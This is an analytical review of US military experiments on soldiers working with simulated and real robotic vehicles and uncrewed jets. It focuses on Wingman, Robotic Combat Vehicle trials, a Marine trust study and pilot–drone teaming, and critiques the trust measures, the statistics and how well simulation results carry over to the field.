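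After the cancellation, there was no FCS unit in which researchers could check whether real commanders also got about 40% of their assessments wrong. In 2015, Kott and colleagues used the results to suggest what might go wrong for people defending computer networks, who also receive more data than they can read. The findings about fixed beliefs and unhelpful collaboration did not depend on any particular vehicle, so they could apply to network defence, at least as hypotheses. Kott and colleagues had similar results from MDC2 and RAID, but both sets came from simulated battles in programmes on which Kott himself was reporting.

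The division of the commander's effort depended much more on the simulated machines. The soldiers considered "seeing" the hardest task and "shooting" the easiest, but the force had long-range precision weapons and a mixture of sensors with different owners and rules. The share of decisions devoted to information might have fallen if the drones had planned their own searches, and jammed weapons links could have made shooting harder. The information manager's 976 seconds also depended on how many images the simulation produced and on the lack of software to identify the targets for him.

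The experiments also do not establish that four people could have run a real unit of this kind. Software calculated how the vehicles moved, so the officers' workload depended on how often the software simulated a robot getting stuck, breaking down or losing contact. In the field, each of these failures would have taken someone away from the battle, and the crew would also have had to arrange repairs.

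Some behaviour depends on both the person and the machine. In later experiments by DARPA and the Army, which Freedberg reported for Breaking Defense, soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions and restricted their tactics. If a robot is capable, the remedy might be training or a display that makes it easier to leave the machine alone, but close supervision may be right for a robot that often gets lost. Experimenters could test this by varying the robot's reliability and measuring whether soldiers adjust how often they intervene.

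## Robotic combat vehicles on a virtual battlefield and on the range

The simulated robots in the Future Combat Systems battles moved as their programmers imagined future robots would. By 2017, the US Army had working software for an armed robotic vehicle called Wingman. Researchers could have people work with that software in a simulation, then have crews use the real vehicle on a firing range.

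Wingman consisted of two Humvees, the Army's common light truck. One carried a crew of five, and the other had no crew and carried a machine gun. (Murray's officers had steered an earlier version of the concept in a game that used no vehicle software.) The main goal was for the pair to pass the Army's gunnery test for ordinary crews.

### Real software in a virtual world

In January 2017, engineers spent three days connecting the vehicle's software to two simulators. *Outcomes from the First Wingman Software-in-the-Loop Integration Event* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's parts. The Robotic Technology Kernel drives the vehicle. The Autonomous Remote Engagement System, or ARES, detects and tracks targets and keeps the gun pointed at them. The Warfighter Machine Interface is a set of touchscreens with maps, video and alerts, laid out differently for the commander,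 the robot's driver and the robot's gunner.

The engineers needed two simulators because neither could do everything. One calculated how the vehicle moved and what its obstacle sensors detected. The other, built with the Unity game engine, drew the targets and the camera pictures and calculated where bullets went. The driving software therefore steered through one virtual world while the driver watched video from another. If a tree stood in different places in the two worlds, the driver could see the robot crash into a tree that the software had avoided. The engineers matched the shape of the ground by sharing elevation data, but expected to have to place the trees by hand.

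They required each component to work the same way whether the parts connected to it were real or simulated, so nobody had to write a special laboratory version of the vehicle's software. When they linked the driving software to ARES, which needs the vehicle's position to aim the gun, they also met the same connection problems as on the real vehicle. This was useful because a scripted robot would not have exposed those problems.

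The virtual range copied a real gunnery course at Camp Grayling, Michigan, including its terrain and target positions. *Advancements Made to the Wingman Software-in-the-Loop (SIL) Simulation* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) lists two main departures from the real set-up: the virtual world supplied all the sensor data, and only three of the five crew members were real people. The testbed had only one scenario at that stage, and the engineers wanted more so that operators would not memorise the course.

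### From a sighting to a shot

An engagement starts when a scout on the crewed vehicle spots a possible target with a long-range sensor and measures the distance to it with a laser. A symbol then appears on the crew's maps, and the commander uses a menu to mark it as hostile. Meanwhile, the robot's driver has stopped the robot at a firing position. The gunner selects the symbol, and ARES swings the gun and its camera towards the target, a feature called slew-to-cue.

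ARES does much of the searching and aiming, but the commander and gunner study the video to confirm what the target is. The gunner reports that the target is identified, the commander gives the order to fire, and the gunner pulls the trigger while ARES holds the aim. The commander then judges from the video whether the shots hit. If the software loses the target after a person has approved firing, it does not fire, and it needs new approval even if it finds the target again.

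Keeping the aiming on board the robot also reduces the effect of radio delay. If the video reaches the gunner half a second late, a person walking across the view has already moved about 70 centimetres, and a gunner aiming by hand would aim at where the person had been. ARES tracks the target from the robot's own camera, and its corrections do not have to cross the radio link.

If the link to the robot fails, the last image may stay on the screen, and a frozen view of an empty road looks much like a live one. The interface therefore puts a red cross over the robot's icon when contact is lost and turns the video red after a set time.

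### The first crews on the range

In October 2018, four soldiers and four Marines at Fort Benning, Georgia, became the first troops to operate Wingman. An engineer drove the crewed Humvee for both teams. In *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) report that the crews began the week with classroom lessons and simulator practice, then moved to the vehicles.

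The crews noticed three major differences between the simulator and the vehicle.

| In the simulator | On the vehicle | Effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The gunner used a game controller | The gun handle had different buttons and sensitivity | The gunner had to learn the controls again |
| The scout's handle sprang back to the centre | The handle stayed where the scout left it | The scout found precise aiming difficult in practice |
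| ARES could swing the gun to a reported target | This feature was off because it gave the wrong elevation | The gunner had to aim by hand |

The vehicle's lack of slew-to-cue matters most for judging the design. Both crews liked the feature in the simulator and asked for it on the vehicle. That is good evidence that they wanted it, but the range trial could not show whether it would work there, since the gunners did all their aiming by remote operation.

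Some of the simulator's faults came from updates. Engineers installed new display software three days before training began, and the gunner at first could not select targets. Brewer, Cerame and colleagues, in *Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, note that constant advances in vehicle autonomy make a crew hard to assess during early design. Crews need an updated simulator to practise on the current system, but last-minute updates may break it. The Wingman team asked for software changes to stop earlier so that it would have time for testing.

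A less obvious fault appeared because crews disarm the gun between targets, a standard practice the developers had not considered. When the gunner disarmed the gun and then squeezed the handle to move it, the software raised the barrel, as designed, and the picture jumped. An engineer who left the gun armed throughout a test would not have seen this. The team switched off the barrel-raising on the vehicle and planned to change the simulator to match. Soldiers could probably have found the problem much earlier in the laboratory if they had used the real handle and followed their usual drill.

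### Who needed which information

The crews reported no information overload and asked for more information: contour lines, a distance scale, the robot's fuel level and a warning when the gun malfunctioned. The commander wanted the list of threats to stay in the same order as new targets arrived, because a list that changes order during a fight is easy to misread.

Several of the requested features already existed. The commander could have chosen another way to sort the threats, and the software had a distance scale that was not working that week. Treating every request as a call for a new feature would have meant rebuilding parts of the interface when a repair or better training was enough.

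The work was also unevenly divided. The robot's driver often had too little to do, while the commander had to go through several menus to mark one target as friendly or hostile. The scout, who had found the target, could not label it. The scout also had no interface screen and sometimes had to climb back into the vehicle for directions. The crews suggested giving the scout a small display and letting the scout label targets, which would reduce the commander's work without adding anyone to the crew.

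Other complaints came from field conditions that a tabletop laboratory setup does not reproduce. The commander's touchscreen responded poorly at about 13°C. The robot's driver had trouble drawing a route on a screen while the crewed Humvee was moving, and a stylus made it harder. Route points appeared in the wrong place because the vehicle estimated its own position inaccurately. The testbed had detailed terrain, but more realistic scenery would not have revealed any of these problems.

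Radio links caused more serious trouble. The Marine crew lost contact with the robot during two runs, and several crew members said this damaged their trust. The interface showed that the link had failed but not what to do about it, so the engineers planned a message telling the crew to wait for the link to return. Crews also wanted the map to show the radio's range, which was about a kilometre. The laboratory computers used a wired network, so hills and distance would not interrupt the link unless somebody programmed an interruption. Participants asked to practise handling such failures before meeting them on the range.

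The simulator did reproduce delays. Crews noticed slow joysticks in the simulator, and long periods of remote operation slowed the displays in both the testbed and the vehicle. Since both ran the same software, engineers could investigate this fault without booking a range.

### What live ammunition changed

Each run had up to seven engagements worth 100 points each. On the range, the crews first practised with an unloaded gun, which the Army calls dry fire, and also with blanks. The table gives their total scores.

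| Crew | Dry runs, in order | Blank run | Live runs, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 519, 672, 683, 677 | 655 | 306, 563 |
| Marines | 477, 516, 601, 579 | 543 | 178, 327 |

On the last day, the soldiers scored 114 points lower with live ammunition than without it, and the Marines 252 points lower. Live rounds had to hit the target, whereas in dry and blank runs the commander decided when the crew had hit it. In those runs, a crew could score well by finding targets quickly and giving the right commands, even if the gun was inaccurate.

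The live runs were easier in that nobody had to drive between shots, because engineers put blocks under the robot's wheels for safety while the gun was loaded. The crews pointed out that most real engagements would involve shooting on the move, which this setup could not test.

Technical faults may account for much of the lost score. Of the 32 problems logged across all the runs, 24 were technical errors and only four involved team coordination. The gun misfired repeatedly, once fired at too high an angle, and another time kept firing after the gunner released a safety switch. Participants said they felt unsafe around the weapon, and in these circumstances a higher score on a trust questionnaire would have been a bad sign.

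These figures compare different kinds of run on the range. Schaefer and colleagues give no scores for the crews' practice in the simulator, and the crews practiced on the Michigan course but did the real runs in Georgia. The event could reveal faults in the simulator, but it could not establish how well a simulated score predicts a live one.

### Cadets try the testbed at West Point

Researchers later used the testbed to look for ways to measure trust and cohesion (how well a team holds together). In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) analyse the performance of 12 pairs of cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point. One cadet in each pair drove the simulated robot and the other fired its gun. The researchers simulated the scout and the driver of the crewed vehicle.

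The cadets had five minutes of instruction and a practice run, then completed two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed visible for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the Army's usual 50 seconds in the second. Average scores rose from 61 to 65 out of 100, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.613). The crews qualified on 27 of 60 engagements in the first exercise and 31 of 60 in the second. Every pair did the easier exercise first, so practice may have cancelled out the effect of having less time.

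The average time from noticing a target to firing fell from 32 seconds to 20. Schaefer and colleagues attribute this to training, but the targets' shorter exposure could have lowered the average by itself, because a crew that needed 70 seconds would no longer have had a target to shoot at. The researchers also believe the crews became more accurate, because the gap between the first shot and the first hit shrank over the engagements. However, the gap shrank within each exercise, widened again at the start of the second, and averaged about six seconds in both.

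The researchers suggest that five minutes of training brought cadets close to a standard that ordinary crews train six months to reach, but this also needs caution. The commander in every crew was a retired master gunner, whom the U.S. Army's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) identifies as Ralph Brewer, one of the researchers. He gave the firing orders and corrected the cadets' aim. His presence made the crews easier to compare, but the scores partly reflect his experience, so they do not show how a crew of beginners would manage alone.

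The cadets' ratings of readiness, confidence and trust mostly averaged between 5.3 and 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the weapon software was lower, at 4.4 among gunners and 4.6 among drivers. Crews that hit targets faster in the second exercise tended to trust the weapon software more (a correlation of −0.627 between hit time and trust). The reported p-value is 0.060, but a correlation of that size in 12 crews should give about 0.03, so one of the figures is probably wrong. Hitting targets faster could have raised trust, or cadets who trusted the software could have used it more and done better.

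The evidence for cohesion is weaker. The researchers found that people who gave high ratings on one question tended to give high ratings on others, which could happen even if the two members of a crew disagreed completely. To measure agreement within crews, they would have had to compare each gunner's answers with the driver's. The Army's headline went even further beyond the evidence, since the participants were cadets and no one measured whether the AI trusted them.

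The study is more convincing about how the crew shared the work. Gunners reported a much higher workload than drivers (p < 0.001), which fits the complaint at Fort Benning that the robot's driver had too little to do. Drivers had higher heart rates throughout, which suggests the opposite, but the wrist sensors were unreliable when people moved. The results from two different groups, one in a laboratory and one on a range, give designers some reason to consider combining the driver's job with another. This would be risky if the driving software often needed help, because the driver's spare time would disappear when the crew was busiest.

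### Thirty soldiers and a vehicle still in design

Wingman was a test vehicle, and the Army also wanted a family of purpose-built Robotic Combat Vehicles. Its Ground Vehicle Systems Center in Michigan ran a series of virtual experiments to find out what the vehicles should carry and how soldiers might fight with them. The U.S. Army's *3rd virtual experiment informs future manned-unmanned teaming missions* (2019) describes how thirty soldiers spent five days in September 2019 using simulated versions against an enemy with capabilities similar to their own.

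The soldiers attacked and defended in open country and in a city. They gave feedback on crew layout and vehicle formations. They also tried target-recognition software, smoke generators, signal boosters, target-marking devices and drones tethered to vehicles. The organisers wanted to know how soldiers coped when radio signals weakened or when a feature required the vehicle to stay still. A tethered drone, for example, may give a better view but leave its vehicle unable to move.

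Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, wanted to know whether a light robotic vehicle could achieve as much as a heavier, better protected one with the same weapons. Experimenters can easily change the armour in a simulation, but they also decide how often the enemy hits a vehicle and what each hit does. If the simulated enemy rarely finds the vehicles, armour will look like a waste of weight. Repeating the battles with an enemy that is better at finding them would show whether the preferred design depends on that assumption.

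The published findings are limited. One infantryman reported that robotic vehicles had marked targets and handed them over to other robotic vehicles, which destroyed them with missiles. This suggests that soldiers could divide the job among several machines. It does not show that a real radio would deliver the target's position in time, or that real target-recognition software would find the target. The Army's account contains no scores, no information on which crew layout or vehicle the soldiers preferred, and no mention of design changes. The Army presented the experiment as preparation for another virtual one in December and a live one in spring 2020.

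### Old carriers as stand-ins for new robots

The live experiment took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The Army still had no purpose-built vehicle, so engineers made robots out of M113s, armoured personnel carriers that had been in service for decades. Soldiers controlled them from modified fighting vehicles. Using old vehicles let the Army test the radios, crew stations and software on real ground, but soldiers could not judge how a new vehicle would ride or survive.

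*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports the scores of four robotic vehicle crews that completed live gunnery runs. Three scored 600, 684 and 685 out of 700. The fourth, the least experienced, scored 299 because its members were slow to find and engage targets. Most of these crews scored higher than both Wingman crews did in their live runs, but the vehicles, software and soldiers all differed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

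Despite the high gunnery scores, the soldiers did not rate the robots as trustworthy or safe. On a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, drivers gave them 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.9 for safety, and gunners gave them 3.5 and 3.7. Both groups were reluctant to use the autonomous functions and did many tasks by hand, so the high scores were poor evidence that autonomy had helped.

The West Point cadets had given much higher ratings, and had trusted the driving software more than the weapon software. Participants at Fort Carson were particularly critical of the driving software, and even gunners who had not used it rated it poorly. The researchers suggest that the drivers may have influenced the gunners. The two studies used different questions and different vehicles, so the numerical difference between their scores is meaningless. Still, a designer who relied on the cadets' ratings might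 have paid too little attention to the driving display.

Several things could explain the contrast. The cadets used their system for less than an hour, with no danger to anyone, and may have seen few failures. The soldiers dealt with faulty displays, unfinished features and live ammunition. They had trained in a simulation before going into the field. If they had answered the same trust questionnaire after that training and again after the range, the results would have shown whether their trust fell when they worked with the real machines or was low from the start.

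The safety limit on the robots' speed in autonomous mode probably contributed. In a hypothetical case, a robot limited to 10 kilometres an hour when driving itself would take six minutes to cover a kilometre, while a soldier steering it at 30 would take two. A soldier in a hurry would take over even if the software drove perfectly. In a simulation without the limit, the same soldier might let the robot drive itself, and the designer would wrongly expect the soldier to have time for other work.

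Coffman was more positive about the equipment. In Defense One's *US Army to Stage Largest Robot Tank Experiment Ever* (2021), he names the human-machine interface among the winners at Fort Carson. But soldiers reported that technical problems with the displays reduced their awareness of what was happening, and the robots' drivers rated their trust in the awareness systems, which included all-round cameras, at 26 out of 100. Both accounts could be right if the controls worked well but the pictures did not, or if the interface was merely better than the other new technology on trial.

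### A larger experiment and a cancelled programme

The Army planned to move from a platoon at Fort Carson to a company of robotic vehicles at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022. It would again integrate the hardware and software in a virtual world before putting them on vehicles. The Robotic Technology Kernel, which had driven Wingman, became the base on which several suppliers could compete to provide parts of the driving software. Engineers could then replace one part without redesigning the whole system. That could be a problem for interface designers, because a new part might change how the robot drives and fails, and soldiers' trust in the earlier version might not carry over.

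A larger exercise is also harder to observe. The Automotive Research Center's *Virtual Experimentation for Soldier Evaluation of Autonomous and Non-Autonomous Technologies* describes a project, begun in late 2022 with the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, to build a common platform for running such experiments in video games. Military engagements can involve 80 to 100 soldiers spread over about five kilometres, and researchers in the field cannot watch every exchange between a soldier and a robot, but a game can record them all. The project also aims to involve soldiers earlier and more often.

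The Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025, before any production vehicle entered service. Any robotic vehicle it buys from 2026 onwards may have different radios, software and crew stations, so the Army would have to test the crew layouts and displays again.

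## Two studies that set simulation beside real robots

The Army's trials of armed robots at Fort Benning and Fort Carson did not settle how far simulator results carry over to the field. Two other studies tried to connect simulation to the field more directly. In one, Marines practised with a small robot in a game and then worked with the real one. In the other, engineers simulated both the soldiers and the robot, then compared the results with a field test.

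### A robot that Marines believed they had trained

In *This Is My Robot*, Yurkovich (2020) tested whether infantry Marines would trust a robot more if they had taught it themselves. He was a Marine Corps major and, like Patton and Murray, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School.

Yurkovich compared two ways of developing a machine's behaviour. In automatic machine learning, specialists choose the data, adjust the algorithms and give the user a finished system. In interactive machine learning, the user takes part in many short rounds of training, for example by showing the machine what to do or rewarding it when it does well. He expected Marines who had trained a robot to be better at predicting its behaviour.

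Earlier evidence came from two experiments by Gutzwiller and Reeder, both run on screens without a real robot. In the first, people more often chose search plans that a human had helped to train, but gave them lower trust ratings. Yurkovich suggests that the ratings were lower because somebody else had trained the plans. *This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper on the Marine study, reports that the later experiment found more trust in behaviour that users had helped to develop.

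Forty male Marines took part in the study at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, in February 2020. Nearly all were about to finish a course for future squad leaders. The robot was a tracked machine small enough for one person to carry. Each Marine first steered a simulated version of it through 38 short exercises, such as moving down hallways, entering rooms and inspecting suspicious objects.

All the Marines did the same exercises, but researchers explained them in two different ways. They told 19 Marines that the robot was learning from the way they drove it, and showed them a diagram of a neural network that changed after each exercise. They told the other 21 that the game would teach them what the robot could do, and that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley.

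The researchers then offered the Marines a choice between steering the real robot by remote control and letting it work autonomously, but intended them all to use the autonomous mode. If a Marine asked for remote control, the researchers pretended that the previous participant had dropped the controller and broken it, and asked the Marine to use the autonomous mode instead.

For the live task, the robot crossed a courtyard and searched a building while the Marine sat in another building with the robot's video on one screen. On a second screen he counted red blocks, a task that stood in for a squad leader's other duties. He had done the same task before the game, so the researchers could see how much the robot distracted him. At the end he answered a 12-question trust survey.

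### The person behind the robot

The real robot could work only by remote control and had learned nothing. A hidden researcher drove it for both groups, as in other Wizard-of-Oz studies.

For the Marines who thought they had trained the robot, this researcher had sat in the room during the game, posing as its creator. He noted whether each Marine drove fast or slowly in the courtyard, whether he inspected a box, whether he raised the robot's camera to peek into a room before entering, and whether he searched round the edges or went straight for the door. He then drove the real robot the way that Marine had played. For the other group, he followed one fixed routine.

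Each Marine in the training group therefore influenced four either-or choices, which allow 16 different robots. He gave no rewards, saw no early attempts and could not correct a mistake. He also could not watch the trained behaviour in the game before the live run, which Yurkovich recognised as a weakness. A squad leader using real interactive learning would probably want such a rehearsal, because software can learn the wrong behaviour. For example, a Marine who drove slowly only because he was unused to the controller might end up with a robot that always crossed courtyards slowly.

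The hidden driver could also do things that software trained on 38 exercises might not. He could recognise a doorway in any light, and he copied the four choices in a building that the Marine had never driven through. The experiment therefore tested how Marines respond when they believe they have trained a robot and it imitates their habits competently, but it did not test interactive machine learning itself.

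### Small differences in trust

Yurkovich predicted that the Marines who believed they had trained the robot would choose the autonomous mode more often and show more signs of trust. He treated fewer glances at the robot's video and less disruption to the counting task as signs of trust.

| Measure | Believed they had trained the robot | Believed it came ready-made | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | 0.167 |
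| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.79 | 4.96 | 0.746 |
| Average number of looks at the robot's screen | 37.2 | 36.6 | 0.82 |
| Extra time on the counting task while the robot worked | 93 seconds | 54 seconds | 0.47 |
| Average time spent in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds | 0.029 |

The difference in the share of Marines who chose autonomy is the most promising sign that training mattered, but it is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 percentage points lower in the training group to about 50 points higher. If the true rates were 63% and 43%, a two-sided test would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

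The trust scores differed slightly in the opposite direction. Plausible values for the difference range from about 0.7 points less trust among the Marines who believed they had trained the robot to about 0.3 points more. Yurkovich blames the inconclusive results partly on a snowstorm and a change in the course's schedule, which cut the sample from a planned 50 to 40. But he had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.72 standard deviations, and the observed difference in trust was 0.21. Reliably detecting one that small would take about 350 people in each group, so ten more Marines would have helped little.

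The only significant result was that the training group spent about four minutes longer in the game on the same exercises. The reported effect size of 3.017 standard deviations, which would mean that the groups hardly overlapped, is almost certainly wrong. The figures labelled as standard deviations match the rest of the test only if they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average and are much smaller. The true effect was probably between 0.6 and 1.1 standard deviations. The degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people are in a test, also suggest that many of the game times were missing, since the reported value is 15.55 and a full set of forty times would give about 34. The test looked for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.058, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

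Yurkovich and colleagues connect the extra time with the choice of mode, and suggest that Marines may prefer a robot they can train. They compare this to the "IKEA effect", the tendency to value something more after helping to build it. A simpler explanation is that Marines who think the robot will copy them have a reason to drive carefully, whether or not they like the idea of training it. That would still be useful to know, because careful demonstrations make better training data.

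The measures of behaviour are also hard to interpret. A Marine may keep looking at the robot's video out of distrust or, as Yurkovich suggests, out of curiosity about whether it learned to peek round doors. When he compared the length of the looks, Yurkovich left out four Marines who had watched only one screen throughout, although by the study's logic a Marine who never looked at the robot trusted it most.

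Yurkovich may not have used the most direct sign of reliance on the robot. When each Marine finished counting, a researcher asked whether he was ready to send his men into the building, even if the robot had not finished searching it. A squad leader who sends them in early is either relying on what the robot has found so far or ignoring the robot. Yurkovich used the question to end the run and does not list the answer among his measures. Recording which rooms the robot had searched by then, and asking the Marine for his reasons, would have linked trust to an important decision.

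### Whether trust carried over

Yurkovich wanted to learn how trust carries over from a virtual environment to a live task. His experiment can't show this, because every Marine played the game and none took the trust survey until after the live run. The average trust score of nearly 5 out of 7 might have come from the game, from watching the real robot for a few minutes, or from attitudes the Marines already had. Their trust might even have fallen when they saw the real robot.

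Both groups did the same virtual exercises, so the design can only test whether one explanation of that experience leads to more trust in the real robot than the other. The comparison is also confounded, because the groups differed in several ways at once. The training group had a researcher in the room during the game and saw a robot with their own habits. The other group heard praise for Silicon Valley and saw a robot that always inspected the box and peeked before entering. If that cautious routine looked more professional than a hurried Marine's own driving, it could have raised trust in that group and hidden a benefit of training.

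The pretence that the controller was broken may also have affected the results. Of the 40 Marines, 19 had asked for remote control and did not get it. Their average trust afterwards was 4.69, compared with 5.04 among those who had chosen autonomy, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.150). The 19 may have trusted the robot less from the start, or the supposedly broken controller may have made the equipment seem unreliable. Yurkovich recognises both explanations and recommends asking about the preferred mode after the live run instead of before it. He also suggests a trust survey at the start, and a competition or penalty so that participants have something to lose.

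Those changes would help, but measuring carry-over also requires a comparison group that does not use the simulation. Some Marines could read a manual for the same twenty minutes that others practise in the game. If both groups answered the survey before this preparation, after it and after the live run, researchers could see whether the game changed the Marines' trust and whether that change lasted after they used the real robot.

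To test whether Marines trusted the robot because they believed they had trained it or because it drove like them, the hidden driver could copy a stranger's driving for some of them. If those Marines wrongly believed they had trained the robot and trusted it just as much, the belief would explain the trust. If they trusted it less, the Marines whose own driving was copied would probably be recognising it.

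A better experiment would also include failures. Yurkovich's plan for the live run contained no deliberate mistakes, so more trust would not have shown better judgement. If both the simulated robot and the real one regularly miss objects behind doors, Marines who have learned this in the game should check behind the doors themselves. If the real robot has a better camera, the same habit wastes their time. Habits carried over from the simulation help only where the real robot fails in the same way, and a survey of general trust would not show whether a habit was useful or mistaken.

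*NPS Researchers, Marines Explore the Trust Factor in Human-Machine Teaming* (Chagoya, 2020), a news item on the Marine Corps website, goes further than the data. It calls the machine an "autonomous robot". In it, Christian Fitzpatrick, one of Yurkovich's supervisors, says the team concluded that Marines would trust unmanned equipment more if they were involved from the start. Neither the survey nor the eye-tracking supports this. The item also says that the Office of Naval Research, which sponsored the work, had used some of the results in larger projects. Anyone planning those projects from the item alone would have mistaken an untested idea for a finding.

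### Simulating the soldier as well

A simulation can also replace the person. *Human-robot interaction modeling and simulation of supervisory control and situational awareness* (Johnson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2010) describes "constructive" soldiers, computer models that supervised an intelligent ground vehicle in a detailed virtual environment. The models did the same tasks as real soldiers in a matching field test with crewed and unmanned vehicles. If such models were accurate, designers could try out hundreds of interfaces without taking soldiers away from their units.

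A soldier with supervisory control gives the vehicle points to drive through instead of steering it. This can be slower than driving, according to *Soldier Machine Interface for Vehicle Formations* (Cosenzo, Capstick and colleagues, 2009). A driver can change formation on the spot, but an unmanned vehicle may have to stop while its operator replans, and by then the situation may have changed again. A simulation therefore has to model how long the operator takes to notice a problem and replan, as well as how the vehicle moves.

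The field test was probably a test that the Army held at Fort Bliss, Texas, in September 2008. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, including Johnson and Metcalfe, describes it. The Army also demonstrated its constructive soldier at the test site.

Thirteen soldiers each rode in a modified Stryker armoured vehicle while directing a smaller robotic one along a desert route of about 3.3 kilometres. They used three kinds of control. In the first, they steered the robot remotely. In the second, the robot drove itself, but they could take over by remote control. In the third, they used a hand control to shift the robot's next distant waypoint, and the robot planned the path and drove itself.

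The obstacles tested whether soldiers knew what the robot could not detect. Its laser sensor could detect barrels, but traffic cones were too short, and the planned route led through a line of them. A soldier had to spot the cones on video and guide the robot around them, but could let the robot avoid the barrels on its own. At other points, the soldiers had to take the robot off the route to read a sign and then bring it back. About once a minute, they also answered a question about their surroundings that they heard over headphones.

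On such a course, an error of one second in the simulated soldier's assumed reaction time could turn a predicted success into a failure. The cones in one section stood 15 metres apart, and the robot would cover that gap in about 3.4 seconds at its top speed of 16 kilometres an hour. A simulated soldier who needs three seconds to see a cone and correct the route will just get through at full speed, but one who needs four will hit cones or have to slow down.

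### A partly successful prediction

Johnson and colleagues found that the models' results matched the real soldiers' in some respects, including situation awareness, but not in others. Their abstract does not specify which predictions failed or by how much. They attribute the mixed results largely to the quality of the assumptions behind the simulated behaviour and of the information they had to derive its rules from.

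The match on situation awareness is encouraging, but its value depends on what the researchers measured. A simulated soldier can answer a question about a barrel if the model records that he looked at it. It is less clear how he could rate a situation as strange or confusing, as the real soldiers did in a questionnaire at Fort Bliss.

With only 13 real soldiers, an inaccurate prediction could also appear to match the results. As a made-up example, suppose the soldiers answered 8 of 12 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 6.8 to 9.2, so predictions of 7 and 9 would both fit. A designer might choose different displays depending on which was right.

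The models also represented average soldiers. A designer could not learn from even a perfect average how the slowest soldier copes with the cones, and an interface that only the average soldier can use will fail for many others. A modeller could give each simulated soldier a different reaction time and willingness to take over, then compare the spread of the results with the real group's.

Johnson and colleagues explain the failed predictions with soldiers' survey answers, experimenters' observations and gaps in knowledge that the researchers had already identified. Suppose that in the model the robot drives itself past every barrel, but real soldiers keep taking over. If the soldiers report that they did not believe the robot had seen the barrels, the modeller knows that the model lacks a rule about trust. If they say that the video arrived too late to judge, the model lacks a delay. The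 two explanations require different changes to both the model and the interface.

But a survey can offer several explanations. To check one, the modellers would have to add it to the simulated soldier, write down new predictions, and run a field test on a different course. Retuning the model until it fits the original test would not show that the explanation is correct.

### Preparing people and predicting them

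The two studies' questions are easy to confuse because both involve a simulation and a field test. Yurkovich wanted to know whether virtual experience changes how a person treats a real robot. The evidence for that is a difference between people who had the experience and people who did not, so the simulation doesn't need to predict any score. Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can forecast how people will perform, which is supported by a small gap between forecast and result. Soldiers don't need to use the simulation for that comparison.

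A simulation can train people well without accurately predicting how they will perform with real robots, or the reverse. A crude game might teach Marines to peek round doors before entering, and so improve their work with the real robot, while giving completely wrong times for searching a building. Another model might predict those times to the second but teach nothing. A trainer would prefer the game, and an engineer deciding how many robots one soldier can supervise would prefer the model.

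Interface designers usually need a third comparison, in which real people do the same task with the same displays in simulation and in the field. The arrangements at Fort Bliss nearly provided this. Before the field runs, the soldiers practised at a copy of their workstation, directing a simulated robot over a virtual model of the same test range. If researchers scored such practice runs with all three kinds of control, they could check whether the control that works best in the simulator also works best in the desert. Half the soldiers would have to start in the simulator and half in the field. If the constructive soldier drove the same course, the researchers could also tell whether a poor forecast came from the model of the person or from the virtual robot or terrain. The virtual robot or terrain would be the more likely source if real soldiers also did much better in the simulator than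 in the field.

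## Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft, from simulator to flight

The US Air Force may soon be able to compare how the same pilots lead uncrewed jets in a simulator and in real flight. Its fighter pilots already lead them in simulated battles, and prototypes of the real jets have been flying since August 2025.

The Air Force calls these jets Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. They would accompany crewed fighters into combat. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that the first batch would all carry weapons and that later ones might carry sensors or electronic warfare equipment (C4ISRNET, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, 2026). The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, where the Y marks a prototype. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by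 2032.

### Giving a jet a task

According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot gives the uncrewed jet broad tactical instructions and leaves it to work out how to follow them. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes a February 2026 flight in which an older General Atomics drone's tasks included flying to waypoints, patrolling an area and engaging simulated enemy aircraft.

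On a patrol, for example, the software would choose the route, height, speed and turns. If it reported an unknown aircraft, the pilot would decide whether to investigate, attack or leave.

The Air Force says the uncrewed jets will not release weapons on their own. A human operator, who has command of the aircraft at all times, makes that decision (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The operator need not be the fighter pilot. In February 2026, an operator on the ground directed a YFQ-42A for more than four hours. *Cockpit or Command Center*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, considers who should be in charge. The choice matters to interface designers because an operator on the ground does not also have to fly a fighter.

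Even when a person decides whether to fire, the software still makes choices that affect the battle. If it takes the jet round the far side of a cloud, the pilot may lose the chance of a shot. If it turns on a radar, it may reveal to the enemy that a fighter is nearby. A pilot therefore needs to be able to limit such choices beforehand, as well as approve each missile launch.

A test pilot who has worked with these aircraft describes another difficulty in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*. A single keystroke changed his job from flying to something like handling a dog. Test pilots learn to stop when a machine does something unexpected, but an autonomous jet's unexpected action may be correct. For example, it might leave its patrol because it has detected a missile the pilot has not seen. A display that gives the reason would help, if the pilot has time to read it.

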